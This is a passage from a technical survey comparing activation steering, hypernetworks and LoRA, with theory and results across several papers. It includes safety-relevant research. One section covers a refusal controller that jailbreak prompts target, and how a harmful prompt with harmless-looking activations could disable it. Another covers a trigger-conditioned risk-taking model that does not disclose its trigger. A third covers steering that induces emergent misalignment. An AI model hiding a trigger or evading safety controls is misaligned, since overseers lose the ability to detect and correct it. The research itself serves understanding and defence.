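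Even with a gate, the module scored well below the 85.7% that Gemma-2-9B reached when the instruction was in the prompt. Some instructions contain a variable, such as the number of sections to write, which a module trained for one attribute cannot receive. For several other instructions, training barely reduced the error in the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that a single direction cannot capture what the prompt does in those cases. A gate can only change how far the module pushes along its fixed direction v.

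### Controllers that act once per prompt

A controller calculates its settings from the prompt and keeps them for the whole reply. Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025), in *Guiding Giants*, built one to make models refuse harmful requests. At each layer l the change is:

h′ = h + α · s · w_l · v

Here v is a fixed refusal direction, s is an overall strength, and w_l is a weight between 0 and 1 for layer l. The controller predicts s and the layer weights, and the developer sets α, which was 2 in the main experiments. Computing v requires no training. It is the average output embedding of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", minus the average for phrases such as "Sure" and "Of course", scaled to length one.

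The controller takes as input the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, joined into one list across the last third of the layers. It passes this list through a hidden layer of 1,024 units. For Llama-3.1-8B the input has 10 × 4,096 = 40,960 numbers, so the controller has about 42 million parameters, twice as many as the rank-8 LoRA counted in the previous section. It outputs only s and one weight for each of the 32 layers, 33 numbers in total.

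The loss asks for a strength of 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on ordinary ones:

λ · mean of (s − 1)² over harmful prompts + (1 − λ) · mean of s² over ordinary prompts

With λ = 0.5, both groups count equally. Training the controller amounts to training a classifier on stored activations, so the language model doesn't have to run during training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the controller raised refusals from 32.0% to 93.0% on ToxicChat, a set of real user requests, and from 12.2% to 78.9% on jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. A judge comparing replies to ordinary instructions preferred the steered model 49.8% of the time, so there was no visible loss of helpfulness. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.0% to 60.8%. However, ordinary instructions are an easy test for a classifier, and harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a harder one.

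To test whether the layer weights matter, Hegazy and colleagues also kept the predicted strength s but set every layer weight to 0.5. Refusals fell from 93.0% to 71.8% on ToxicChat and from 78.9% to 58.6% on jailbreak prompts. They conclude that steering has to be specific to each layer.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the loss, which contains s but not the layer weights. Training changes the hidden layer from which the controller calculates both, but the connections from that layer to the layer weights receive no gradient from this loss, so they should stay close to their random starting values. The average layer weight was 0.509, about what an untrained output of this kind would give. Hegazy and colleagues argue that the shared hidden layer trains the weights indirectly, citing patterns that differ between categories of harm. But random connections to a trained hidden layer would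 also produce different patterns for different inputs. The ablation may therefore show only that one distribution over layers worked better than a uniform one. Repeating it with several random starting points would help settle this.

An attacker can also exploit a controller in a way that wouldn't work on a constant vector. Hegazy and colleagues note that a harmful prompt whose activations look harmless would bring s close to zero and switch off the protection.

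Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, predict the direction as well. Their method, L2S, works on LLaVA-v1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They built it because a single behaviour can require different replies to different questions. To answer safely, for example, the model should decline a question about hacking a bank account but recommend a professional when asked about financial stability.

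To build the training data, they append a desired and an undesired continuation to each question. For the hacking question, one continuation treats the request as harmful and the other treats it as safe. Subtracting the activations at the end of the second from those at the end of the first gives a steering vector z for that question. When the model is in use nobody has written these continuations, so a small network g has to predict z from the activation h at the last token of the question. The basic loss is the squared error:

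‖z − g(h)‖²

The version used in practice adds two more measures of distance. The network compresses 4,096 numbers to 100, applies tanh, and expands the result back to 4,096. It has about 820,000 parameters and the shape of a bottleneck adapter, but it runs only once per question, and the model then adds the same vector to every token of the answer. Once the activations are stored, training takes between ten seconds and about a minute, because it doesn't require backpropagation through the language model.

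On a safety benchmark, L2S lowered the average share of answers classed as unsafe from 27.6% to 8.2%. A fixed vector, averaged over continuations about harmful activities, lowered it to 8.9%, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.75). L2S did better on legal, financial and medical questions, where 39.5% of its answers referred the user to an expert, compared with 27.6% for the fixed vector. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 76 questions, which would mean 30 answers compared with 21. The result supports making the steering depend on the input, but the sample is small.

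The evidence is better on POPE, a set of questions about whether a given object is in an image. L2S raised accuracy on the easiest subset from 84.1% to 87.7%, while the fixed vector lowered it slightly, to 83.5%. The right answer is "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the rest, so the directions towards the right answer probably largely cancel when averaged. If they do, changing the steering factor could not make the fixed vector work.

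### Hypernetworks that turn a description into a vector

All the modules so far need new training for each behaviour. A hypernetwork, a network that produces the parameters of another module, can avoid this. HyperSteer (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) takes a written description, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and produces a steering vector. The model adds this vector to the residual stream at layer 20 for every token.

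They built three versions, which differ in what the hypernetwork receives:

- The first receives only the description, so it always gives the same vector for the same behaviour.
- The second receives the description followed by the user's prompt.
- The third receives the description and also the residual stream that the main model computes from the user's prompt. At each of its layers, a cross-attention sublayer brings in this information.

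In all three, a small network converts the final activation at the last token into the steering vector. The hypernetwork is trained on the loss for example replies with the vector applied, and the gradient reaches it through the frozen model. The training examples cover the 16,000 descriptions in AxBench.

Access to the main model's activations helped most. With descriptions from the training set and new user prompts, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.512 with the first version, 0.547 with the second and 0.742 with the third. The second version receives the same text as the third, so most of the improvement must come from the way the third processes the prompt. The third version also works on descriptions outside the training set, but less well.

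Sun and colleagues then changed parts of the third version and tested each variant on ten concepts after one pass through the training data:

| Hypernetwork | Descriptions from training | New descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 layers, pretrained | 0.733 | 0.623 |
| 20 layers, random start | 0.601 | 0.582 |
| 8 layers | 0.721 | 0.610 |
| 4 layers | 0.713 | 0.597 |
| 2 layers | 0.707 | 0.549 |

Initializing the hypernetwork from the weights of a trained language model matters, presumably because its output has to reflect what the description means. Depth has only a small effect on descriptions from the training set, where two layers already give most of the score. It has a larger effect on new descriptions. With ten concepts, the small differences are uncertain.

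The first version can also be trained to reproduce existing steering vectors instead of example replies. The two methods scored almost the same on known descriptions, at 0.511 and 0.517, but the second would require training a separate vector for every description in the training set, which removes most of the saving.

The computation saved depends on how many behaviours a developer needs. Training one separate vector took about 666 trillion operations. Sun and colleagues measured the computation the hypernetwork needed to reach the same loss and divided it by the number of descriptions. According to their fitted curve, the hypernetwork starts to need less computation per description than a separate vector at about 280 descriptions, and eventually needs about 88 trillion operations for each.

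### Flow methods that move activations in several steps

HyperSteer calculates one vector and adds it to every token. FLAS (flow-based activation steering), from Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, moves each token's residual stream in several small steps and recalculates the direction before each one:

h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) · u(h_k, kT/N, c)

The network u takes the current activation h_k, the time kT/N and the description c, and outputs the direction and speed at which to move the activation. This is repeated for N steps, normally three, over a total time T. The model then continues from h_N instead of the original activation. T acts as a steering factor, since increasing it moves the activation further. If u always outputs the same vector for a description, the steps add up to T times that vector, which is ordinary steering.

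The network has the structure of one transformer layer. At each step it adds an encoding of the time to the activation, brings in the description through cross-attention, shares information between tokens through self-attention, and applies an MLP. The first two layers of the main model, which stay frozen, encode the description. The network has 97.6 million trained parameters for Gemma-2-2B and 255 million for Gemma-2-9B.

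FLAS adds a penalty to the loss on example replies:

0.1 · (average cosine similarity between the final steps for different descriptions)

The penalty keeps the network from learning the same general direction for every description. During training, T varies at random between 0.5 and 2, much as RePS varies the steering factor, so the developer doesn't have to search for a separate strength for each concept. With Gemma-2-2B at T = 2, FLAS scored 1.025 on AxBench descriptions from its training set and almost as high on new ones.

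Jin and colleagues tested how parts of the design affected the score on new descriptions. Removing cross-attention lowered the score from 1.015 to 0.109, as expected, because the network no longer received the description. Removing self-attention lowered it only to 0.969, and removing the penalty on similar directions lowered it to 0.932. The score was 0.837 with one step, 0.970 with two, and 1.020 with ten, which was not significantly better than with three. Adding a second or third layer to the network did not help either.

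The network learned curved paths. In a ten-step version, the later steps pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.7, but the early steps had a similarity below 0.25 to the later ones. The total change also differed between tokens, with an average similarity of 0.29, whereas a constant vector would give 1. Jin and colleagues conclude that effective steering requires curved paths that vary by token.

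The experiments support a weaker claim. Several steps work better than one, but some of the gain may come from extra computation, since three steps take three passes through the network and no experiment tried a single step with a deeper network. The experiments also didn't include a version that had to apply the same change to every token, so the variation between tokens could be partly incidental.

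### Small interventions from large networks

Calling these methods "lightweight" can mean either that the module applies few values to the model or that the network generating those values has few trained parameters.

| Method and model | What the network produces | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PSR at one layer, Llama-3.1-8B | One strength per token | 8,193, including the vector |
| L2S, LLaVA-v1.5 | One vector of 4,096 numbers per prompt | About 0.8 million |
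| Weighted steering controller, Llama-3.1-8B | 33 strengths per prompt | About 42 million |
| FLAS, Gemma-2-2B | A change of 2,304 numbers per token | 97.6 million |
| HyperSteer with cross-attention, Gemma-2-2B | One vector of 2,304 numbers per description and prompt | 2.62 billion |

HyperSteer is the extreme case because it uses a large control module to make a small intervention. The module is a hypernetwork that produces a steering vector. It is a copy of the main model with the last few layers removed and cross-attention added to the rest. For Gemma-2-2B, it keeps 22 of 26 layers, each about 18% larger than the original, so the hypernetwork is almost exactly the size of the model it steers. It has more than a million trained parameters for every number in the vector.

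A single network shared between thousands of behaviours can still be larger than thousands of separate steering vectors combined. A collection of 16,000 steering vectors for Gemma-2-2B would contain about 37 million numbers, less than half the size of the FLAS network and about a seventieth of HyperSteer. Unlike the vectors, these networks can handle new descriptions and adapt to each prompt.

Whether the generator has to stay in memory depends on its inputs. The first version of HyperSteer uses only the description, so a developer can generate a vector once, save it and delete the hypernetwork. The cross-attention version has to run again for every user prompt. Jin and colleagues found that with this version, Gemma-2-2B took 3.5 times as long to process the prompt but no longer than usual to write the reply. With FLAS, it took 1.6 times as long to process the prompt and 1.5 times as long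 to generate each new token, because the FLAS network runs at every token.

### When a simpler module is enough

Applying constant vectors at every layer removes much of the need for a gate. Heyman and Vandeputte compared both designs on the three traits, with each steering factor adjusted so that replies were as coherent as those from prompting. All the modules in this table learned from prompted activations:

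| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Gated vector, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Gated vectors, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The gate adds 9 to 25 points at one layer. With modules at all layers, it adds 5 points on one model, makes almost no difference on another and subtracts 3 on the third.

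The main model's frozen nonlinear layers can make the effect of a constant vector vary between tokens, so they probably do part of what a gate does. In Llama-3.2-3B, adding a constant vector at one layer initially left the activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did. In later layers the activations moved closer to the prompted ones, and the strength of the change began to vary between tokens as it does with a prompt. When constant vectors were added at every layer, the activations closely matched the prompted ones through much of the model.

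The choice of training loss can affect a module's score more than adding a gate does. On AxBench with Gemma-2-9B, training a constant vector at one layer on prompted activations instead of example replies raised its score from 0.633 to 0.903. With a gate, the corresponding scores were 0.667 and 0.900. On Gemma-2-2B, a gate lowered the score of all-layer modules trained on example replies from 0.792 to 0.690, but it helped when the same modules were trained on prompted activations. Adila and colleagues' linear and nonlinear adapters also performed almost equally well.

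Formatting instructions are harder to enforce with constant vectors. With modules trained on example replies at every layer, Gemma-2-9B followed 50.4% of the instructions using constant vectors and 71.9% using gated ones. However, its replies were less coherent with gated vectors, scoring 82.3 compared with 94.4 for constant ones. Mistral-7B followed more instructions with constant vectors (69.2%) than with gated ones (61.1%). A developer who can place a vector at every layer therefore has good reason to try constant vectors first, and to add a gate only if it improves results for the model and behaviour in question.

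## Theory: when changing activations equals changing weights

Steering vectors change activations, while LoRA and full fine-tuning change weights. Within a single matrix multiplication, however, Xu and colleagues write all three as changes to one formula. A weight matrix W turns its input h into Wh + b, where b, the bias, is a fixed list of numbers that the model adds to every output. With an intervention, this becomes:

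(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Here ΔW is a change to the matrix, Δb is a change to the bias, and m₁ and m₂ are steering factors. The output changes by m₁ΔWh + m₂Δb, and only the first term depends on the input.

| Method | Change to W | Change to b | Movement of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | None | v | m₂v |
| LoRA | BA | None | m₁BAh |
| Fine-tuning one matrix and its bias | ΔW | Δb | m₁ΔWh + m₂Δb |

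Adding a steering vector v to the residual stream after an MLP has exactly the same effect as adding v to the bias of the MLP's last linear layer, provided nothing rescales the MLP's output before it joins the stream. Developers can therefore build the vector into the weights permanently.

LoReFT also fits the formula. It acts on the residual stream itself, so the matrix it changes is the identity matrix I. In LoReFT's notation, its formula rearranges to (I + Rᵀ(W − R))h + Rᵀb, which has an input-dependent part and a constant part. Gated vectors don't fit because the ReLU in the gate makes their strength a nonlinear function of h.

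The methods share a formula but aren't interchangeable, because no single vector can reproduce BAh exactly if BAh differs between inputs. How much this matters in practice depends on how much BAh differs.

### When LoRA acts like a steering vector

In a rank-1 LoRA, B is a single column u and A is a single row aᵀ. The change is u(aᵀh), which is the fixed direction u multiplied by the number aᵀh. Suppose u = (3, −1). The table shows the change at three tokens for two choices of a:

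| Input h | aᵀh for a = (0.2, 0) | Change | aᵀh for a = (0, 1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 2.0 | (6, −2) | 1 | (3, −1) |
| (10, −2) | 2.0 | (6, −2) | −2 | (−6, 2) |
| (11, 3) | 2.2 | (6.6, −2.2) | 3 | (9, −3) |

With a = (0.2, 0), aᵀh barely varies across tokens. The average change, about (6.2, −2.1), is close to the right change for every token, so a steering vector could replace the LoRA with little loss. With a = (0, 1), the average change is about (2, −0.7), which is much too small for the third token and points the wrong way for the second.

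The same reasoning works at any rank. If h̄ is the average input, then:

BAh = BAh̄ + BA(h − h̄)

The first term is constant and is equivalent to a steering vector, which leaves out the second term. The constant term's share of the effect is its squared length divided by the average squared length of BAh. In the example, this share is 99.8% for the first choice of a and 9.5% for the second. It is high when A responds mainly to something all inputs have in common.

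A rank-1 update has only one direction available, so every change in both halves of the table lies on the same line. Anyone inspecting a trained module therefore has to check the sign and size of the change as well as its direction.

### Comparing the two kinds of change inside an MLP

The affine formula covers one matrix, but an MLP has several with a nonlinear step between them. Adila and colleagues analyse the gated MLP found in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models:

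GLU(h) = W_d z, where z = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

W_g and W_u each expand h to the MLP's width. The function φ acts on each entry of W_g h separately, and ⊙ multiplies the result by W_u h, entry by entry. W_d then projects the product z back to the width of the residual stream.

Adila and colleagues ask what happens to the output when h changes by a small amount Δh, and what happens when the three matrices change slightly. They keep only the first-order terms, which are proportional to the size of the change. Writing s for φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h), which measures how sensitive z is to the gate, the results are:

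- steering before the MLP: W_d[ s ⊙ (W_gΔh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_uΔh) ]
- changing the weights: W_d[ s ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h) ] + (ΔW_d)z

The bracketed parts have the same form, but one passes the change to h through the old matrices, while the other passes the old h through the changed matrices. The extra term (ΔW_d)z has no counterpart in steering. Each number in z determines how strongly the MLP writes one column of W_d to the residual stream. Steering before the MLP can change these strengths, but changing W_d alters the columns themselves.

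Adila and colleagues conclude that steering before the MLP cannot account for this term. This is true if the formulas are matched term by term, but steering there may still be able to produce the same change in the output. To first order, Δh changes the output by a square matrix times Δh. If that matrix is invertible, every small change in the output, including (ΔW_d)z, has a Δh that produces it. This Δh would have to be recalculated for each input, and it might be too large for the approximation to hold. A fixed vector or a small linear module generally cannot supply it.

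Steering after the MLP avoids the problem, because the module can add the missing term directly to the output.

### Why intervene after the whole layer

A module that reads only the MLP's output still lacks information from the residual stream, which also carries the layer's original input and whatever attention has added. Adila and colleagues therefore place their adapter after the MLP's output has joined the stream, a position they call post-block.

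A steering vector has the same effect at either position, because adding v to one part of a sum also adds v to the total. The position matters only for modules that compute their change from what they read. In the extreme case where the MLP outputs zero for every input, a module that reads only that output always receives zero, so it can do no more than a fixed vector.

A linear module after the whole layer cannot always imitate a linear module after the MLP, because it sees the MLP's output only as part of a sum. Adila and colleagues derive the smallest possible error, as a share of the squared size of the change to be imitated:

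relative error = Σ wᵢ sin²θᵢ

Each weight wᵢ is the share of the wanted change's squared size that belongs to one of its main patterns across tokens. The angle θᵢ measures how far that pattern is from anything a linear module could read off the full stream. The error is zero if a linear module can read every pattern off the full stream. It is enough for the MLP's outputs and the rest of the stream to occupy separate subspaces, but Adila and colleagues note that this is uncommon in practice.

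They also found that the MLP's output in a small Llama-3.2 model was 40% to 70% of the size of the whole layer's output on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. They conclude that steering after the MLP can cover at most 70% of the change from fine-tuning. The measurement doesn't establish that, because it compares the sizes of activations, not of the changes that fine-tuning makes to them. Their accuracy results, within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average, are better evidence for the position, although their method also differs from others in placing a module at every layer.

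### A function that needs both kinds of change

Activation changes and weight changes can also complement each other. Adila and colleagues show this with a simplified layer that outputs x + F(x), where x is the layer's input and F(x) is the MLP's contribution. In their two-dimensional example, F is ReLU and both x and F(x) lie along the horizontal axis, so the unmodified layer outputs (x + F(x), 0).

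- Changing the MLP's output weights gives (x + α₁F(x), α₂F(x)). It can rescale F(x) and send some of it to the vertical axis, but the original x always passes through unchanged.
- A linear module after the layer gives (β₁(x + F(x)), β₂(x + F(x))). It can rescale the sum but cannot treat x and F(x) differently.
- The two together can produce γ₁x + γ₂F(x) on the horizontal axis for almost any γ₁ and γ₂.

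Suppose the desired horizontal output is 3x + F(x), which is 8 at x = 2 and −6 at x = −2. Changing the weights alone cannot achieve this, because F(−2) is 0 and the output at −2 stays at −2. The module alone would have to multiply x + F(x) by 2 at x = 2, where it equals 4, and by 3 at x = −2. If the weight change first reduces F(x) to a third, the module can multiply everything by 3, which gives 3x + F(x) at both points.

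The general version of this result holds whenever the matrix that the module applies to the stream is invertible. The printed proof inverts a slightly different matrix, but the correction is simple. The limits on each method are narrow. A nonlinear module alone could solve the example by applying a different multiplier at each point, because the sum is positive at one and negative at the other. Full fine-tuning could also change F itself.

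Training both parts together doesn't automatically make use of this. Early in training, both are updated to reduce the same remaining errors. If the MLP's internal values and the layer's output vary in similar ways, the two parts learn nearly the same thing. Adila and colleagues found this in three layers of a Llama model, where the 50 leading directions of the two updates matched almost one to one. To prevent this, they remove from the module's output every direction that the LoRA matrix B already uses.

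### Where the derivations stop applying

The comparison inside the MLP holds only for small changes. A gated MLP multiplies two numbers that both depend on h. The simplest case is h × h. At h = 10, raising h by 0.1 changes the product by 2.01, close to the first-order estimate of 2.00. Raising h by 10 changes it by 300, but the estimate is 200.

Steering in practice is often closer to the second case, because the factors that Wu and colleagues use make the added vector about as long as the residual stream vector. At that strength, the terms left out of the first-order comparison can be as large as those it includes, so the comparison is of little use for predicting what the model will do.

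Adila and colleagues also analyze each layer separately. They define the ideal change at a layer as the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original model's. If a module could reproduce this difference exactly at every layer, the steered model would behave like the fine-tuned one. A low-rank module only approximates it, and the error at one layer changes the input to all later layers. The theory doesn't cover how these errors accumulate, so experiments have to test whether the approximation is good enough.

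### Preference and utility as log-odds

Larger changes require a different approach, and Xu and colleagues study them by measuring outputs at many steering factors. They start with two replies to the same prompt q: one that shows the target concept, A_p, and one that shows its opposite, A_n. They assume that the probability of each reply is a product of two parts:

- P(A_p | q) = P(useful) × P(positive)
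- P(A_n | q) = P(useful) × P(negative)

P(useful) is the same for both replies, and P(positive) and P(negative) add up to 1. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(useful), and adding them leaves only P(useful). This gives two measures:

- preference log-odds = log( P(A_p | q) / P(A_n | q) )
- utility log-odds = log( S / (1 − S) ), where S = P(A_p | q) + P(A_n | q)

Suppose the model gives a candid reply a probability of 0.03 and a flattering one 0.01. The preference log-odds are log 3, or 1.1, and the utility log-odds are log(0.04/0.96), or −3.2. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.006 and 0.0001, the preference log-odds rise to 4.1 but the utility log-odds fall to −5.1. The candid reply is now 60 times as likely as the flattering one, up from 3 times, but both replies are less likely than before.

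Preference is easy to interpret because it is the difference between the two replies' losses. Utility is a more doubtful measure. It falls if the model starts to write a third, equally good reply, even though the user is no worse off. Long replies are also a problem because their probabilities are tiny. For example, a reply of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. Xu and colleagues optionally use the average loss per token instead, but S is then no longer a probability and can exceed 1, where the formula is undefined.

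### The three-stage curve

Xu and colleagues compared steering vectors, LoRA and direct fine-tuning of one MLP matrix, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B. They tested psychopathy, power-seeking and ten AxBench concepts. As the steering factor m moves away from zero, preference typically changes in proportion to m at first, then the curve bends and levels off, while utility declines from a peak at or near zero.

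Their explanation is that training leaves a model able to process only a limited region of activation space, which they call the activation manifold. Activations from ordinary inputs lie in or near this region. A small push along the steering direction changes preference while keeping the activation close to the region, but a large push moves it to where the later layers don't work reliably, and ability falls.

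To turn this into a curve, they introduce a validity factor D(m), which is 1 when activations are fully usable and falls towards 0 as they leave the region:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the factor at which validity is highest, L sets how far one can steer before validity drops, and p sets how steeply it drops. Positive and negative factors have separate values of all three. The predicted curves are:

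- preference log-odds = (km + c)D(m) + e
- utility log-odds = c′D(m) + e′

The slope k measures how well the steering direction matches the model's own direction for the concept. Xu and colleagues give utility no such slope because they assume the steering direction doesn't itself point towards better or worse text.

The formula can reproduce all three stages. With k = 1, L = 100, p = ½ and the other constants at zero, preference is 1.96 at m = 2, 7.1 at m = 10, 9.5 at m = 30 and 9.95 at m = 100. Over the same range, validity falls from 0.98 to 0.1. Preference levels off when p = ½, but it would eventually fall if p were larger and keep growing if p were smaller.

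Only the two log-odds formulas in this account are derived, and they rest on the assumption that each probability splits into usefulness and preference. Xu and colleagues assumed that the region exists and that the model loses ability when activations leave it. They chose the shape of D(m) because it is smooth and declines gradually. They fitted the constants to the measured curves but did not measure how far the steered activations were from the region.

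The fits are close, with R² above 0.95 in most settings (1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average). But the preference curve has up to nine adjustable constants, so it could fit many smooth curves whatever their cause.

Predicting new data is harder. Xu and colleagues fitted the curves on training prompts and applied them unchanged to test prompts. These are the average R² values for interventions trained on example responses:

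| Intervention | Gemma, preference | Gemma, utility | Qwen, preference | Qwen, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| LoRA | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Fine-tuned matrix | −0.81 | 0.86 | −3.79 | −1.14 |

The worst value was −12.03, for preference in Qwen with a fine-tuned matrix on AxBench. Refitting the constants on the test prompts restored a good fit in most cases, so the general shape carries over better than the constants do. The order of the rows is what the affine formula would suggest, because only a steering vector makes the same initial change for every prompt. However, the test isn't clean, because AxBench had only eight test examples per concept and the interventions had also been trained on the training prompts, so overfitting could produce the same order.

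Xu and colleagues also turned the two measures into a training loss, SPLIT, which keeps both replies likely while requiring a minimum difference between them. On Gemma, steering vectors trained with SPLIT scored 1.65 out of 2 on AxBench, compared with 1.56 for RePS and 1.45 for training on example responses. With LoRA, SPLIT scored 1.64, slightly below RePS at 1.65. These results provide little evidence about the activation region, since the loss uses only the probabilities of the replies.

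### LoRA modules that learned a nearly constant vector

Inspecting trained modules shows whether their changes are nearly constant. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) does this for out-of-context reasoning, a kind of generalisation in which a model draws a conclusion that its training examples imply but never state. For example, after training on distances between "City 12345" and real cities, a model can name the real city that "City 12345" stands for.

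Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRA modules on Gemma 3 12B, either at every layer or on one MLP matrix in a single layer. They trained the model to choose risky or safe options, locate hidden cities or predict the output of unnamed functions, then tested whether it could describe its own attitude to risk, identify the city or explain the function. On these tasks, a module in the best single layer did at least as well as modules in all layers.

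They then recorded what the single-layer module added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarity between these additions almost always had an absolute value near 1. The additions therefore lay along one line, although a rank-64 module could have used 64 directions. This doesn't show that they were constant, because absolute cosine similarity ignores size and sign.

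Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by extracting one vector from the module, scaling it to the module's average strength and using it in the module's place. On the function task, the extracted vectors worked in early layers, but they worked less consistently than LoRA and generalised less well. Vectors trained from scratch matched or beat LoRA on all three tasks. For cities and functions, however, they added the trained vector only at the tokens of the codename. A change of bias would affect every token, so in these cases the result depends partly on which tokens receive the vector.

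They suggest that both kinds of training find a representation of the concept that the model already has. There is some support for this in the case of caution, where the vector extracted at layer 22 pointed towards words such as "cautious" and "lowering". Vectors for the other tasks had no readable meaning, and training the same function vector with different random seeds produced quite different directions. Many vectors can apparently produce the same behaviour, which makes it harder to claim that training recovers one existing representation.

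A fourth task shows why a constant change can produce behaviour that varies with the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained the model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A single vector, always added at the last token, achieved nearly perfect accuracy on new prompts of the same kind. The vector seems to make the last token attend to the trigger if there is one. When the researchers restored the original attention queries at that token in all layers, the trigger stopped working. Both this model and the LoRA version failed to report that they had a trigger.

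Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended the comparison to rank-1 modules. They trained models to take economic risks, write insecure code or manipulate a partner into saying a secret word, and tested whether the models could describe what they had learned. The table gives the share of correct self-descriptions:

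| Intervention | Economic risk | Insecure code | Word "ring" | Word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-rank LoRA, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 LoRA, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 LoRA | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Trained vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Because a rank-1 module has only one output direction, the extracted vector tests whether a constant can replace aᵀh. It can for economic risk, but for insecure code the score falls from 0.85 to 0.76, so the variation in aᵀh probably helps somewhat there. The trained vector's score did not fall, which suggests that a constant change was sufficient even where the module hadn't learned exactly a constant change. The rank-1 scores come from the best layer for each task, which favours them slightly. The tests also measure only how the models described themselves, not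 how often they wrote insecure code.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A vector that shifts the model's general character would be a natural explanation.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They trained a LoRA on insecure code for Qwen3.5-27B, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same 6,000 prompts, and averaged the difference at each layer. Adding these averages to the original model's activations produced harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, at a higher overall rate than the fine-tuned model. At greater strengths, harmful answers became less common as the text broke down, which fits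 the decline in utility that Xu and colleagues describe.

So the constant part of the change can cause broad misbehaviour. But the main experiments used a steering factor of 3, which makes the vector three times as large as the average change from fine-tuning, so they don't measure how much the vector contributes at its normal size in the fine-tuned model.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) estimates that contribution in Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf found a small set of directions in the original model by having it read the same replies attributed to a reckless speaker and to a careful one. Adding these directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing them from a fine-tuned model while it wrote eliminated 36% of its misalignment (confidence interval 17% to 52%). The remainder may depend on other directions, or the removal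 may have been incomplete.

Nadaf's training experiments are also relevant to whether changing activations is equivalent to changing weights. Removing the directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Preventing the weight updates from writing along the same directions had no effect on misalignment (26.6% compared with 26.7%). That result is plausible because a weight update can write in other directions, which later layers then convert into the blocked ones. But the two experiments trained different sets of matrices, so they don't isolate the difference between activations and weights. Removing the directions from the activations also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have blocked more than misalignment.

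Part of the effect seems to depend on attention. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three rank-32 LoRA versions of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. In each version, they replaced the outputs of five selected attention heads with those of the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for medical advice, from 50.7% to 12.5% for financial and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. These modules therefore do more than add one constant vector after one MLP. Each head might still contribute a nearly constant vector, but the experiment didn't test this. It also used only nine prompts.

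### Reasoning modules whose effect varies by token

Rank-1 modules trained for reasoning are the clearest exception. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) trained Qwen-2.5-32B on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. It put a rank-1 module on each of the seven matrices in all 64 layers, giving 448 values of aᵀh per token. On three benchmarks, these modules achieved 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 23% to 50%, compared with 60% for full fine-tuning.

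The values of aᵀh were far from constant. One module responded mainly to the word "Wait", which often marks a point where the model reconsiders its reasoning. Another responded to single-letter variables, and a third to the numbers in the names of molecules. Ward and colleagues also tried the output directions as steering vectors, with inconclusive results. The vectors had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times their normal size, and the model then tended to keep going back over its reasoning.

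Better reasoning doesn't always require a change that varies with the input. The constant vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained on rewards usually matched full fine-tuning. Ward and colleagues instead trained on another model's solutions, and learning from these may require more specific changes at particular words. In their later study, Sinii and colleagues found that the vector in the second-to-last layer acted through the MLP and the final conversion to token scores, leaving attention patterns largely unchanged. It made words that describe steps in a procedure more likely.

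Constant vectors fell short in a few cases, including the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, and LoRA fully closed most of these gaps. Sinii and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's finer control over what it adds to the residual stream. This fits the affine formula, where LoRA has an input-dependent term that a steering vector lacks. But LoRA also has many more parameters and acts on matrices inside each layer, so the comparison doesn't show which of these advantages closed the gaps.

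## Experiments on how large a module must be

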